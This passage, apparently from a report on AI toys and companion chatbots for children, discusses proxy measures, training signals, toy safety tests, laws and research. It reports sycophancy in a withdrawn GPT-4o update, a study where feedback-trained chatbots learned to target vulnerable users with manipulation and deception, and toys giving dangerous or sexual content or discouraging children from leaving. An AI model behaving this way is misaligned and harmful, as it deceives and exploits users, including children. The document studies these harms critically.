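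Few measures fully meet Prentice's criterion, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". The infant DQ in Zurich did not meet it, since infant DQ accounted for only part of the adult gap in cognitive scores. Some surrogates come much closer. Buyse and colleagues found that, in one type of early breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival.

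A good surrogate can also get worse as treatment changes. For advanced bowel cancer, the equivalent figure was 98% when few later treatments were available, and 46% in a more recent analysis. An AI caregiver would similarly change a child's circumstances. If children who talk more at home tend to develop better, this may be because attentive parents get children talking. A toy could increase the amount of talk without providing that attention, so the old correlation would not show that the toy helps.

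### Omitted, badly measured or measured too early

A proxy can go wrong in ways that need different repairs:

| Fault | Example from childcare | Would more of the same data help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy omits something the child needs | A chart of feeds and baths | No | Add a measure of the missing care, or protect time for it |
| The proxy measures the right thing badly | Contact minutes that include silent holding | Only with random error | Check the records against close observation |
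| The proxy measures the right thing too early | Emotional problems at age six in children adopted from Romania | No, not until the children are older | Follow the children up, and look for early signs that predict the later problem |

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a different classification, by Manheim and Garrabrant. They divide Goodhart's law into four variants, roughly according to what breaks the link between the measure and the goal: chance error (regressional), extreme conditions (extremal), a mistaken idea of cause and effect (causal), or somebody gaming the measure (adversarial). Their classification is useful for predicting what optimisation will do to a proxy, but the table is more useful for deciding what to change.

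A measure can have several faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Infant survival did not capture relational care, and it was measured decades before some of the effects appeared in adulthood. A home that replaced its feeding chart with expert observation of every nurse would learn much more about the relational care its babies received, but it still would not know how they would fare as adults.

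A few days of closely observing a few children can reveal care that the records omit or measure badly, but detecting problems that have not yet appeared requires follow-up. Manyara and colleagues advise researchers who rely on a surrogate outcome to consider also recording the later outcome, even in a trial too small to draw firm conclusions about it, because others can use those data to check how good the surrogate was.

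## What AI toys and companion chatbots are trained and tested to do

AI developers have published aims for their chatbots that cover much more than a feeding chart does. But they need numerical measures to train a chatbot and approve it for release, and most of these measure individual replies or how much people like and use the product.

### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, and the company uses the document in training. Claude should consider the long-term flourishing of the person it is helping as well as their immediate request. It should avoid flattery and not encourage people to use it more than is good for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support too.

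Askell and colleagues accept any reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard works for an adult who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming, but it is little use for a four-year-old with a talking toy, who cannot judge how a year of playing with it might affect them. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but other companies can use Claude to build products for younger people.

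OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But a lonely person may return every evening because nobody else is around, and a count of visits cannot distinguish that person from someone who returns for help with a spreadsheet.

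According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this commitment requires someone to decide which time is beneficial. Under the principles in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 ahead of other goals and encourage them to build relationships offline.

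These are real wellbeing objectives, but we can't tell from them what the companies reward. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and deliberately leaves training details out of it.

### From an aim to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write replies to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many signals, including whether a reply is correct and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

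One common signal comes from people who read two replies and choose the better one. They cannot read every reply, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose A. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. The score therefore measures what a rater thinks just after reading, not how the user is doing a month later.

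A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a reply. It can cover things a hurried rater overlooks, such as whether the chatbot asked if the user had anyone to talk to. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics for long, complex conversations. It says the rubrics are for evaluating ChatGPT, but does not say whether it also uses them as rewards in training.

Critics of companion apps worry most about conversation length as a training signal, and at least one company has documented using it. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues at the companion app Chai used data from users' conversations to train a model to predict which replies would keep people engaged. The app then discarded replies with low predicted scores. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and the share of users who came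 back rose by more than 30%. These figures don't measure whether users were better off, and Chai may have changed its methods since.

| Signal | What it records | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Whether behaviour fits the developer's aims | Training of Claude and ChatGPT |
| Choice between two replies | Which reply a person prefers | Training of ChatGPT, and tests on its users before release |
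| Rubric | Whether a reply meets listed criteria | Evaluation of ChatGPT |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user liked a reply | Training of ChatGPT in April 2025, and tests on its users |
| Conversation length | How long people keep talking | Selection of replies on Chai in 2023 |
| Return visits | Whether people come back | OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT |

Return visits may influence ChatGPT even if they aren't a training signal. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI wanted to increase daily users by 5% by the end of 2025. The report does not show that OpenAI used this target in training. But managers trying to meet it might choose the more habit-forming of two candidate models, which would have an effect similar to training on return visits.

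Any use of these signals in talking toys is only suspected, because toy makers do not appear to have published what they reward in training. Many may not train models themselves. A toy company can take another company's general-purpose model, write instructions for the character and add filters. The toy's manner then comes largely from training aimed at adults.

Some toys behave as if they were trying to keep children talking. FlowingData (2025) quotes a consumer group's finding that two toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go. Training that rewards longer conversations could produce this behaviour, but so could an instruction to play a loving friend who hates goodbyes.

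### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

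An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business idea, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank reply scores higher until thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. After that, training favours flattery, even when the main signal, which scores the frank reply higher, still has most of the weight.

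OpenAI's checks before release gave little warning of the update's sycophancy. The standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

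This is good evidence that a signal can pull a chatbot away from its developer's stated aim, but weaker evidence about thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also noticed the problem quickly because anyone could see the flattery in individual replies. An update that gradually led people to see less of their friends would have taken longer than a weekend to notice.

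A controlled experiment isolates the effect of user feedback better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive them. In one conversation, a chatbot told a recovering addict to take some methamphetamine to get through the week.

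The chatbots learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. They identified those users and behaved properly with the rest, so average results could look fine. Safety training or an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real people may give less exploitable feedback than simulated ones, and a developer would normally combine user feedback with other signals. Still, a test on typical adults could easily miss a problem that mainly affects lonely teenagers.

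### What developers and benchmarks test

In May 2025, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested replies in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It was researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of its release process. In October 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests.

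Anthropic has published wellbeing-related results on sycophancy and on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. In those conversations, Claude should respond with compassion and direct the person to a helpline, a professional, or trusted friends or family.

Independent groups have also built benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that anyone can run on several models. INTIMA, released in 2025 by Giada Pistilli and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, consists of 368 messages like those people send to AI companions. It scores whether a reply encourages the user to treat the chatbot as a companion or maintains a boundary. The four models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

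HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, uses about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It tests each model with its normal instructions, with instructions to put wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard wellbeing. Most models turned harmful when told to disregard it. This matters for toys and companion apps because the company selling the product writes the instructions.

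These benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they cannot measure what happens to users after they read a reply. A chatbot that suggests phoning a friend gets the same score whether the user makes the call or keeps chatting.

### What consumer groups test in toys

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first of the annual toy safety reports from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, to include AI chatbot toys. It reported that these toys could have disturbing conversations. Their filters varied in quality and sometimes failed completely.

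Two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One, a stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The other was a plastic bunny for children as young as three.

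The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a toy could pass a five-minute check and still fail in a longer conversation with a child.

PIRG also found that two other toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and that one of them took photos unexpectedly, even in a mode that was supposed to prevent it.

In NBC News's own test, a plush cat readily described rape and executions in graphic detail, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

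Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) considers how AI toys might affect children's development and attachment, as well as content and privacy. Those possible effects are part of why it rates the toys' risk as "Unacceptable". The rating is a judgement about what could happen, based on tests of three toys rather than measurements of children who had lived with them.

Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A list of forbidden topics doesn't cover this, because a toy could avoid them all and still do most of the talking. A tester could estimate the balance from a recording of a child playing with the toy.

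R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, told Daily Voice that if young children keep getting AI companions, nobody will know all the long-term effects until the first generation has grown up. That may be true of effects in adulthood, but some effects of a toy might appear early if anyone looked for them, since the Zurich homes had already delayed children's development by 11 months.

### Rules on toys and companion chatbots

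California's ban on toys with companion chatbots was not yet in force in early December 2026, according to *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (KQED, 2026). The blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) gives January 1 as the start date and describes the ban as covering toys for children under 16.

Governor Gavin Newsom also signed other bills in September. The package includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

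An earlier California law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also required them to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. In November 2025, New York had introduced a similar duty to respond to suicidal thoughts.

Amazon has moved faster than legislators. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. Within about ten days, Amazon had removed most of them, but eBay had not.

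*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands need Amazon's advance approval to sell AI toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said it was unclear how Amazon would approve such toys in future. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the requirements cover anything beyond what a toy says and records.

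### Harms that surfaced as lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts under their consumer protection laws (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

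Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to confide in it and at times discouraged them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If this is true, ChatGPT did the opposite of what OpenAI's principles for teenagers require.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It accepts that no system can be perfect and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. The alleged incidents may all predate that release. The states reply that the current version is not clearly safer, and Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

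No court has ruled on these allegations. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

The alleged harms became public through complaints, after people had used the product. Complaints are a poor way to monitor wellbeing because they cover the worst cases and don't show how common the problem is. They also depend on somebody noticing the harm and blaming the chatbot for it. A family may sue after a suicide, but hardly anyone would sue because a child had become slightly worse at making friends. A three-year-old with a talking toy, like an infant in an institution, cannot complain.

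### What each check covers

| Check | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | A single reply, as the user felt about it at the time |
| Sycophancy and crisis tests | A single reply or conversation |
| INTIMA and HumaneBench | A single reply |
| Physicians' rubrics | A whole conversation |
| PIRG's tests for forbidden content | Replies, including some in long conversations |
| Privacy tests | An input: what the toy records |
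| California's toy ban, session limits and break reminders | An input: whether a child uses the product, and for how long |
| Return visits | Use over weeks or months, but not its effect on the user |
| Lawsuits | Alleged lasting harm to particular people, after the event |

None of the release tests described here follows users for months to see how they are doing. Return visits come closest in duration, but they measure the product's success. Of the examples above, only the lawsuits concern lasting effects on a person, though researchers have studied such effects separately.

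### The case for checkable rules

Content and privacy tests are still worthwhile. A toy that tells a three-year-old where to find the knives could cause an injury the same day, long before anyone could measure an effect on attachment. Infant homes were right to care about clean milk for the same reason.

Rules about individual replies are also easy to enforce. A regulator can ask a toy where the matches are, record the answer and fine the company, whereas a rule that toys must support healthy development would lead to years of argument between experts. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that rules make violations easier to identify and do not depend on anyone's good sense. They think rules are most appropriate where mistakes would do serious harm.

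Repeating the same test also lets parents compare products, and the same product across years, without relying only on manufacturers' promises. In 2025 PIRG found that Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, would talk at length about sex and tell users where to find knives. Its manufacturer, FoloToy, suspended sales for a time and promised a review. In the 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Alilo, the maker of the plastic bunny, made a similar promise after failing in 2025, but its toy failed again.

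AI toys are so new that nobody seems to have measured how many injuries such rules prevent. There is some encouraging evidence from older products. American manufacturers of child-resistant medicine packaging test it by having young children try to open it. The economist Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that the packaging requirement had reduced the death rate from swallowing prescription drugs among children under five by up to 45%. The test works well partly because it is so close to the harm it is meant to prevent, since children who can't open a bottle in the test probably can't open it at home.

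Tests for forbidden topics also track the harm from bad advice much more closely than any harm to a child's relationships. A toy could pass PIRG's content tests and still spend four hours a day talking to a child about dinosaurs. Rules can also have side effects. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, may learn to protect itself instead of meeting that person's needs. A toy could avoid every forbidden topic by answering each difficult question with "ask a grown-up", which does not help a child when no grown-up is there.

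## Whether an AI can supply the relational care that institutions lacked

In 2010 the journal *Interaction Studies* ran a debate about what would happen to young children if machines looked after them for long periods with no adult present. Childcare robots could barely hold a conversation then, so the participants argued mainly from research on attachment and deprivation. Researchers can now observe children playing with toys that talk fluently, but they have not yet done so over long periods.

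### The Sharkeys' case against robot nannies

The debate began with Noel and Amanda Sharkey's *The crying shame of robot nannies*. Companies in Japan and South Korea were developing robots that could recognise a child's face, set quizzes and send video to a parent's phone. The Sharkeys expected that in 5 to 15 years robots would be able to keep a child safe and amused for much longer than a television can, which would let parents stay away for longer.

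They argued that children would accept this because children readily treat responsive robots as companions. In one study, preschoolers played with a stuffed dog and with AIBO, Sony's robotic dog. When researchers asked whether each dog was alive or had a mind, the children gave similar answers for both. But they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot only 39 times.

The Sharkeys worried mainly that a robot could respond to a child without understanding why the child was upset. It might recognise a crying face but not know whether the child had lost a toy or suffered abuse. A good caregiver guesses the cause, watches what happens and guesses again. The Sharkeys expected a child in a robot's care to form an insecure attachment at best, and thought that near-exclusive robot care could lead to an attachment disorder.

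The Sharkeys also asked whether a robot would have been better than the little human contact children got in Romania's institutions. Nobody could ethically test this on children, so they looked at Harlow's experiments on monkeys, which had developed abnormally even with a cloth dummy to cling to. Monkeys whose dummy hung from the ceiling and swung did better than those with a fixed one, and monkeys that grew up with dogs did better still. The Sharkeys concluded that a robot might be better than nothing, but only as a last resort. They feared that underfunded services would use "better than nothing" as a reason not to hire staff.

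Their claim about ordinary use was much milder. They thought a couple of hours a day with a robot was probably no worse than watching television, as long as adults were careful about what the robot could do.

The Sharkeys also noticed a gap in the law. A British court had sentenced two parents to two years in prison for leaving a 16-month-old alone on about three occasions, for up to three hours. If a robot had been there to prevent accidents and call the parents home, the prosecution would have had to rely on emotional harm, which is harder to prove. A court that looks mainly at physical danger can overlook emotional harm, much as doctors did when they judged infant homes by deaths and infections.

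### The replies

Joanna Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with many of these points but thought the Sharkeys had exaggerated the danger. She expected manufacturers, fearing lawsuits, to sell their robots as toys or monitors with warnings attached. She thought that parents would treat the robots like televisions, that somebody would still have to be near enough to deal with an emergency, and that robots would mostly add to human care.

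She was right that companies would sell these machines as toys, but they also widely market generative AI toys as learning companions or friends, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*.

Bryson worried that some children might come to prefer machines to people because machines are more predictable, and that they might carry this preference into adult life. She also thought that AI companions might help some children, for example by giving them stability.

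*Strange Carers*, by Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt, distinguishes a child's bond with someone from its security with them, which people often confuse. A child has a bond with someone if it prefers that person to others, would not accept a substitute, and grieves if the person goes. A child is secure with someone if it expects that person to be available, responsive and competent, and so feels free to explore. A child can have a bond with a parent it cannot rely on. A child who hugs a robot and says "I love you" therefore gives some evidence of a bond, but hardly any of security.

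They compared a part-time robot carer to a nurse working under a doctor. The robot handles routine matters and hands control back to the parent when something goes wrong. They thought a child in this arrangement would probably be attached only to the parent, and that the parent's care would largely determine how the child developed. On this view, a robot can still harm a child who isn't attached to it. If a parent reaches for the robot whenever the child is demanding, the child learns that the parent is not available.

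Whitby, in *Oversold, unregulated, and unethical*, accepted the evidence of risk and asked what to do about it. He expected well-meaning parents to slide into overuse gradually. At first they would stay in the next room and limit the time. Then work would get busier, the child would seem content, and the camera feed on their phone would make everything look safe. He thought the difference between a little use and far too much still mattered, even though nobody could say exactly when use became excessive.

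Whitby wanted professional bodies to write codes of practice at once, because legislation takes longer. Courts already treat the profession's code on electrical wiring as the technical standard, although it has no formal legal force. He also wanted the codes to hold manufacturers responsible, so that a warning on the box could not shift the blame to parents.

In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) answered that they had chosen the extreme case on purpose, just as engineers often test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble started. They agreed with Bryson and Whitby that robots would probably enter childcare by stealth, without false advertising. They warned that the helpful nurse in *Strange Carers* might take over more of the minding with each upgrade. They also took up the psychologist Gail Melson's point that robots could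 reduce the time children spend with people even if nobody used them as full-time carers.

Nearly all the commentators thought exclusive care by a robot was a bad idea. They disagreed about how much care parents would hand over to robots, and how much robot care a child could have before it did harm. The Sharkeys admitted they did not know whether the risks of exclusive care shrink steadily as the hours fall or disappear below some level, and no study has settled the question since.

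### Where the comparison with institutions breaks down

| | Infant home in 1950s Zurich | Talking toy in a family home |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the child's day | Nearly all of it | A small part, in most homes |
| Other care | Occasional family visits | Parents, relatives, nursery staff |
| Competition for attention | Several babies for each nurse | Usually none |
| What interrupts the relationship | Shifts, holidays, resignations | Software updates, or the company closing |
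| Touch | Brief, mostly during feeding and washing | The child can hold the toy, but it cannot hold the child |
| Usual starting age | First weeks of life | About three |

The Sharkeys pictured a machine that would take over physical care, allowing parents to leave. Today's toys can hold a conversation but cannot change a nappy or make lunch, so an adult still has to be around. Emmi Pikler saw in Budapest that meals, baths and bedtime are also when many small children get an adult's full attention, and current toys do not take over those tasks. A household robot that could wash and feed children would threaten relational care more than a talking toy would, even if the robot could not speak.

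The starting age matters too. Most children who get a talking toy have already spent about three years forming attachments to people. Parents use motorised bassinets from birth, but these are also the least worrying product for the part of the night when the baby is asleep. In the 2010 debate, Wendell Wallach suggested that a baby sleeping in a robot's rocking arms would do no worse than one sleeping alone in a crib, and the Sharkeys agreed about that case.

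The biggest difference is that attention was scarce in institutions, where a few adults cared for many children. An AI service can answer thousands of children at once and does not get tired. A shortage of staff, which explains much of what happened in institutions, therefore cannot explain any harm from AI toys.

The evidence that young children need relational care applies here too, but it cannot show that a toy takes that care away from a particular child or that a toy could replace it.

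### Are prompt answers enough?

In the Cambridge study, a three-year-old told a toy called Gabbo, "I'm sad." Gabbo misheard, told the child not to worry, described itself as a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. This quick, cheerful answer may have taught the child that sadness was not worth discussing. When a five-year-old said "I love you," the reply was a friendly reminder to keep to the guidelines.

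Some of these failures will disappear with better speech recognition, and parents mishear children as well. The harder test is whether a toy can notice its mistake and try something else, as a parent usually does after seeing the child's face. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes a boy who wanted a toy to stop talking. He told it to go to bed, but it recognised only "go to sleep", so it carried on. He said afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Bryson's fear that children would find machines more dependable than people looks premature for this generation of toys, but it could still come true once the toys work properly.

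Touch is a more obvious limitation. The children in Cambridge hugged and kissed Gabbo, a soft toy, but it cannot pick up a crying child. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, conclude that robots do not yet provide the bodily regulation that comes from prolonged contact, such as sharing warmth. The lack of such contact probably matters a great deal for a baby and much less for a seven-year-old.

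An AI could provide more continuity than an institution. Caregivers in institutions came and went, while a toy can keep the same voice and draw on earlier conversations for years. Khan and Blagrove mention families who still had a robot four years after a six-month trial ended. But a toy that depends on servers works only as long as somebody pays for them. In December 2024 Embodied, the American maker of a $799 children's robot called Moxie, told owners that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working, which parents then had to explain to their children.

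Shared experience is harder to supply. A storytelling robot called ELLA told a girl named Sarah about a pink axolotl. Delighted, she asked it to wait and ran off to fetch her own toy axolotl. While she was gone, the robot asked its next question about the story. When she came back and held up the toy, the robot explained the word "gumption". *ELLA* (2026), which reports the robot's trial in family homes, leaves the use of objects in the room to future versions. A camera and a better model might fix this particular exchange.

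Other kinds of sharing need more than a camera. Sharkey and Sharkey cite an experiment in which ten-month-olds reached an apparent sheer drop covered with glass. They crawled on if their mothers smiled and backed away if their mothers looked afraid. To give that kind of guidance, a machine would have to predict what the child was about to do and judge whether it was sensible for that child.

It is less clear whether a caregiver needs a personal stake. A parent who misjudges a child lives with the consequences for years, while a toy maker mostly risks losing a customer. A baby perceives only the caregiver's behaviour, so a machine that behaved exactly like a devoted parent might do just as well. The stake seems to matter because it keeps a person trying when the work is dull and nobody is checking. The foster parents in Bucharest committed themselves to the children, and caregivers in St Petersburg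 had deliberately held back before the project there, but in both places commitment came with more time and steadier contact, so its separate effect is unknown.

Some designers want to build these qualities into AI caregivers. *DinoCompanion* (2025) describes a robot for children based on attachment theory, along with a benchmark of ten "attachment competencies" on which expert raters largely agreed. This is more ambitious than avoiding forbidden topics, but a benchmark can only show that the robot responds as experts think a good caregiver would, not whether a child feels secure with it.

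Khan and Blagrove set out how to find out, in four questions:

1. Does the tie last, with this particular robot, and does the person want to be near it and mind losing it?
2. Does the person choose this robot over a matching one they do not know?
3. Does this robot's presence change the person's body, for example by lowering stress hormones?
4. Does the person go to it when frightened, and explore more freely when it is there?

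They call a tie an attachment only if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are yes, and an affective social bond if the answers to the first three are yes. They then applied the questions to a sample of published studies of people and robots. Only one of these studies had explicitly tested whether people preferred their own robot, and none had shown both that preference and an effect on the body.

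The study that came closest to testing question 4 looked at children at home during a real separation from someone. The children touched their robot more while that person was away, much as a frightened child seeks out a parent. But the researchers only compared families with and without a robot and never offered a second, unfamiliar one, so the children might have clung to any robot, or to a blanket.

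There is no good evidence that a robot has ever served as a child's attachment figure, and hardly anyone has studied the question properly. This weakens both the fear that children are already attached to their toys and the hope that toys could make neglected children secure. Current toys can supply a small part of relational care, namely a familiar voice that answers, often wrongly, for as long as the company keeps the service running.

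### Replacing an attentive adult, or replacing nobody

Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) points out that some toys promise endless conversation. An hour with a toy replaces time spent on something else, so its effect depends on what the child would otherwise have done.

Suppose a four-year-old gets three hours a day of undivided attention from adults. An hour with a toy doesn't reduce that attention if it replaces an hour of cartoons, but reduces it by a third if it replaces an hour with a parent. A usage log would show the same hour in both cases. If a parent joins in and talks about the story, the hour may even add to the attention the child gets.

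The Sharkeys collected shopping-site reviews that show robot childcare at its worst, though they could not confirm that the reviews were genuine. One parent was pleased that a Hello Kitty robot kept an 18-month-old occupied for hours. Another wrote that their son "hardly even talks to me at all" and had stopped asking to go to the park. These parents counted a quiet child as a success, as Schlossmann had in Düsseldorf.

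SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports that most parents in Robb and Mann's American survey did not want an AI toy to be their child's friend, though nearly one in five did. But Whitby argued that overuse does not depend on what parents intend at the start.

A toy can also replace an adult in a single brief conversation. Emily Goodacre, one of the Cambridge researchers, worries that children will tell a toy about a feeling when they might have told an adult. If the toy misreads the feeling, the child gets no comfort from either. Children could end up having their most important conversations with a toy even if they spend as much time with their parents as before.

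An AI toy doesn't replace human company for a child who would otherwise sit alone in a bedroom or wait in a hospital for a parent to come back, and it might help the child learn some language. NPR's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) describes a hypothesis by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl that young brains are primed to learn through social interaction, which would explain why babies pick up language much better from a live person than from a screen. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who gives deaf children cochlear implants, thinks AI can partly trigger this kind of learning where television cannot. She finds this both hopeful and alarming.

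The hardest case is an actual institution. Suppose somebody had put a talking machine beside every crib in Zurich's institutions. The babies' test results might well have improved, since language was their weakest area, but they would still have had nobody to hold them or come to know them. An official who saw the better scores would also have had less reason to look for foster families. The machines would have done the babies some immediate good, but might have kept them in institutions longer.

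*Designing an AI-Responsive Early Childhood Curriculum* cites a review of 29 studies of generative AI in early education, in which the reported benefits consistently depended on an adult taking an active part. If the same is true of AI toys, they will help least the children who have no adult to play with.

### Studies of children

There is very little research on children and generative AI toys. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in June 2026, is a news article with no new data. Spichak reports that the Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies, all from 2019 to 2022, before the current generation of chatbots. Companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025.

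*A super-duper awesome pet* gives a detailed account of how the Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. The children were affectionate and curious, but the toy was poor at the kinds of play that matter most at that age. It could not always tell a parent's voice from the child's, so three-way play broke down. When a child offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and changed the subject. The team chose areas with a lot of poverty and kept the study small so that they could watch closely, but 14 children are too few to show how common any reaction is.

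Dangol and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 use three toys from Gabbo's maker at the University of Washington, in two sessions with 45 minutes of activities each. The children began by asking the toys their names and birthdays, and one girl hugged hers when it said its favourite number. As the toys kept giving answers that missed the point, the children shook them, shouted at them and tried to confuse them with impossible sums. According to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), they eventually called the toys "ugly" and "evil". These children regularly help researchers design technology, and adults sat with them throughout, so a child alone at home might be less bold.

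*ELLA* is the only one of the three that followed children at home. Ten children aged four to six kept the robot for eight days and used it for a total of 1.4 hours each on average. The robot told each child stories built around four words that the parents had picked because the child did not know them. By the end, children recognised on average 2.6 more of the four words.

Some of that gain is probably real, since several children also used the new words elsewhere. Jason, aged five, called himself "clumsy" when a toy he was building fell apart. But there was no comparison group, and the parents knew the words and could have taught them. The children were also tested by choosing pictures. Such tests usually offer four pictures, so a child who guessed would get about one word in four right. Even in this short trial, Andrew, aged four, decided that the robot did not want to talk to him after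 it failed to understand that he wanted another story.

### Studies of adults and older people

Researchers have run randomised trials of companion chatbots with adults. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation between self-reports.

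*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

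The trial did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this may reflect lonely people talking to chatbots more rather than heavy use causing harm. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it could compare different versions but could not show how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, and that reduced contact with people explains the link. Melson feared this displacement of human contact in 2010. The finding is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because people who are already withdrawing from friends may take up AI companions.

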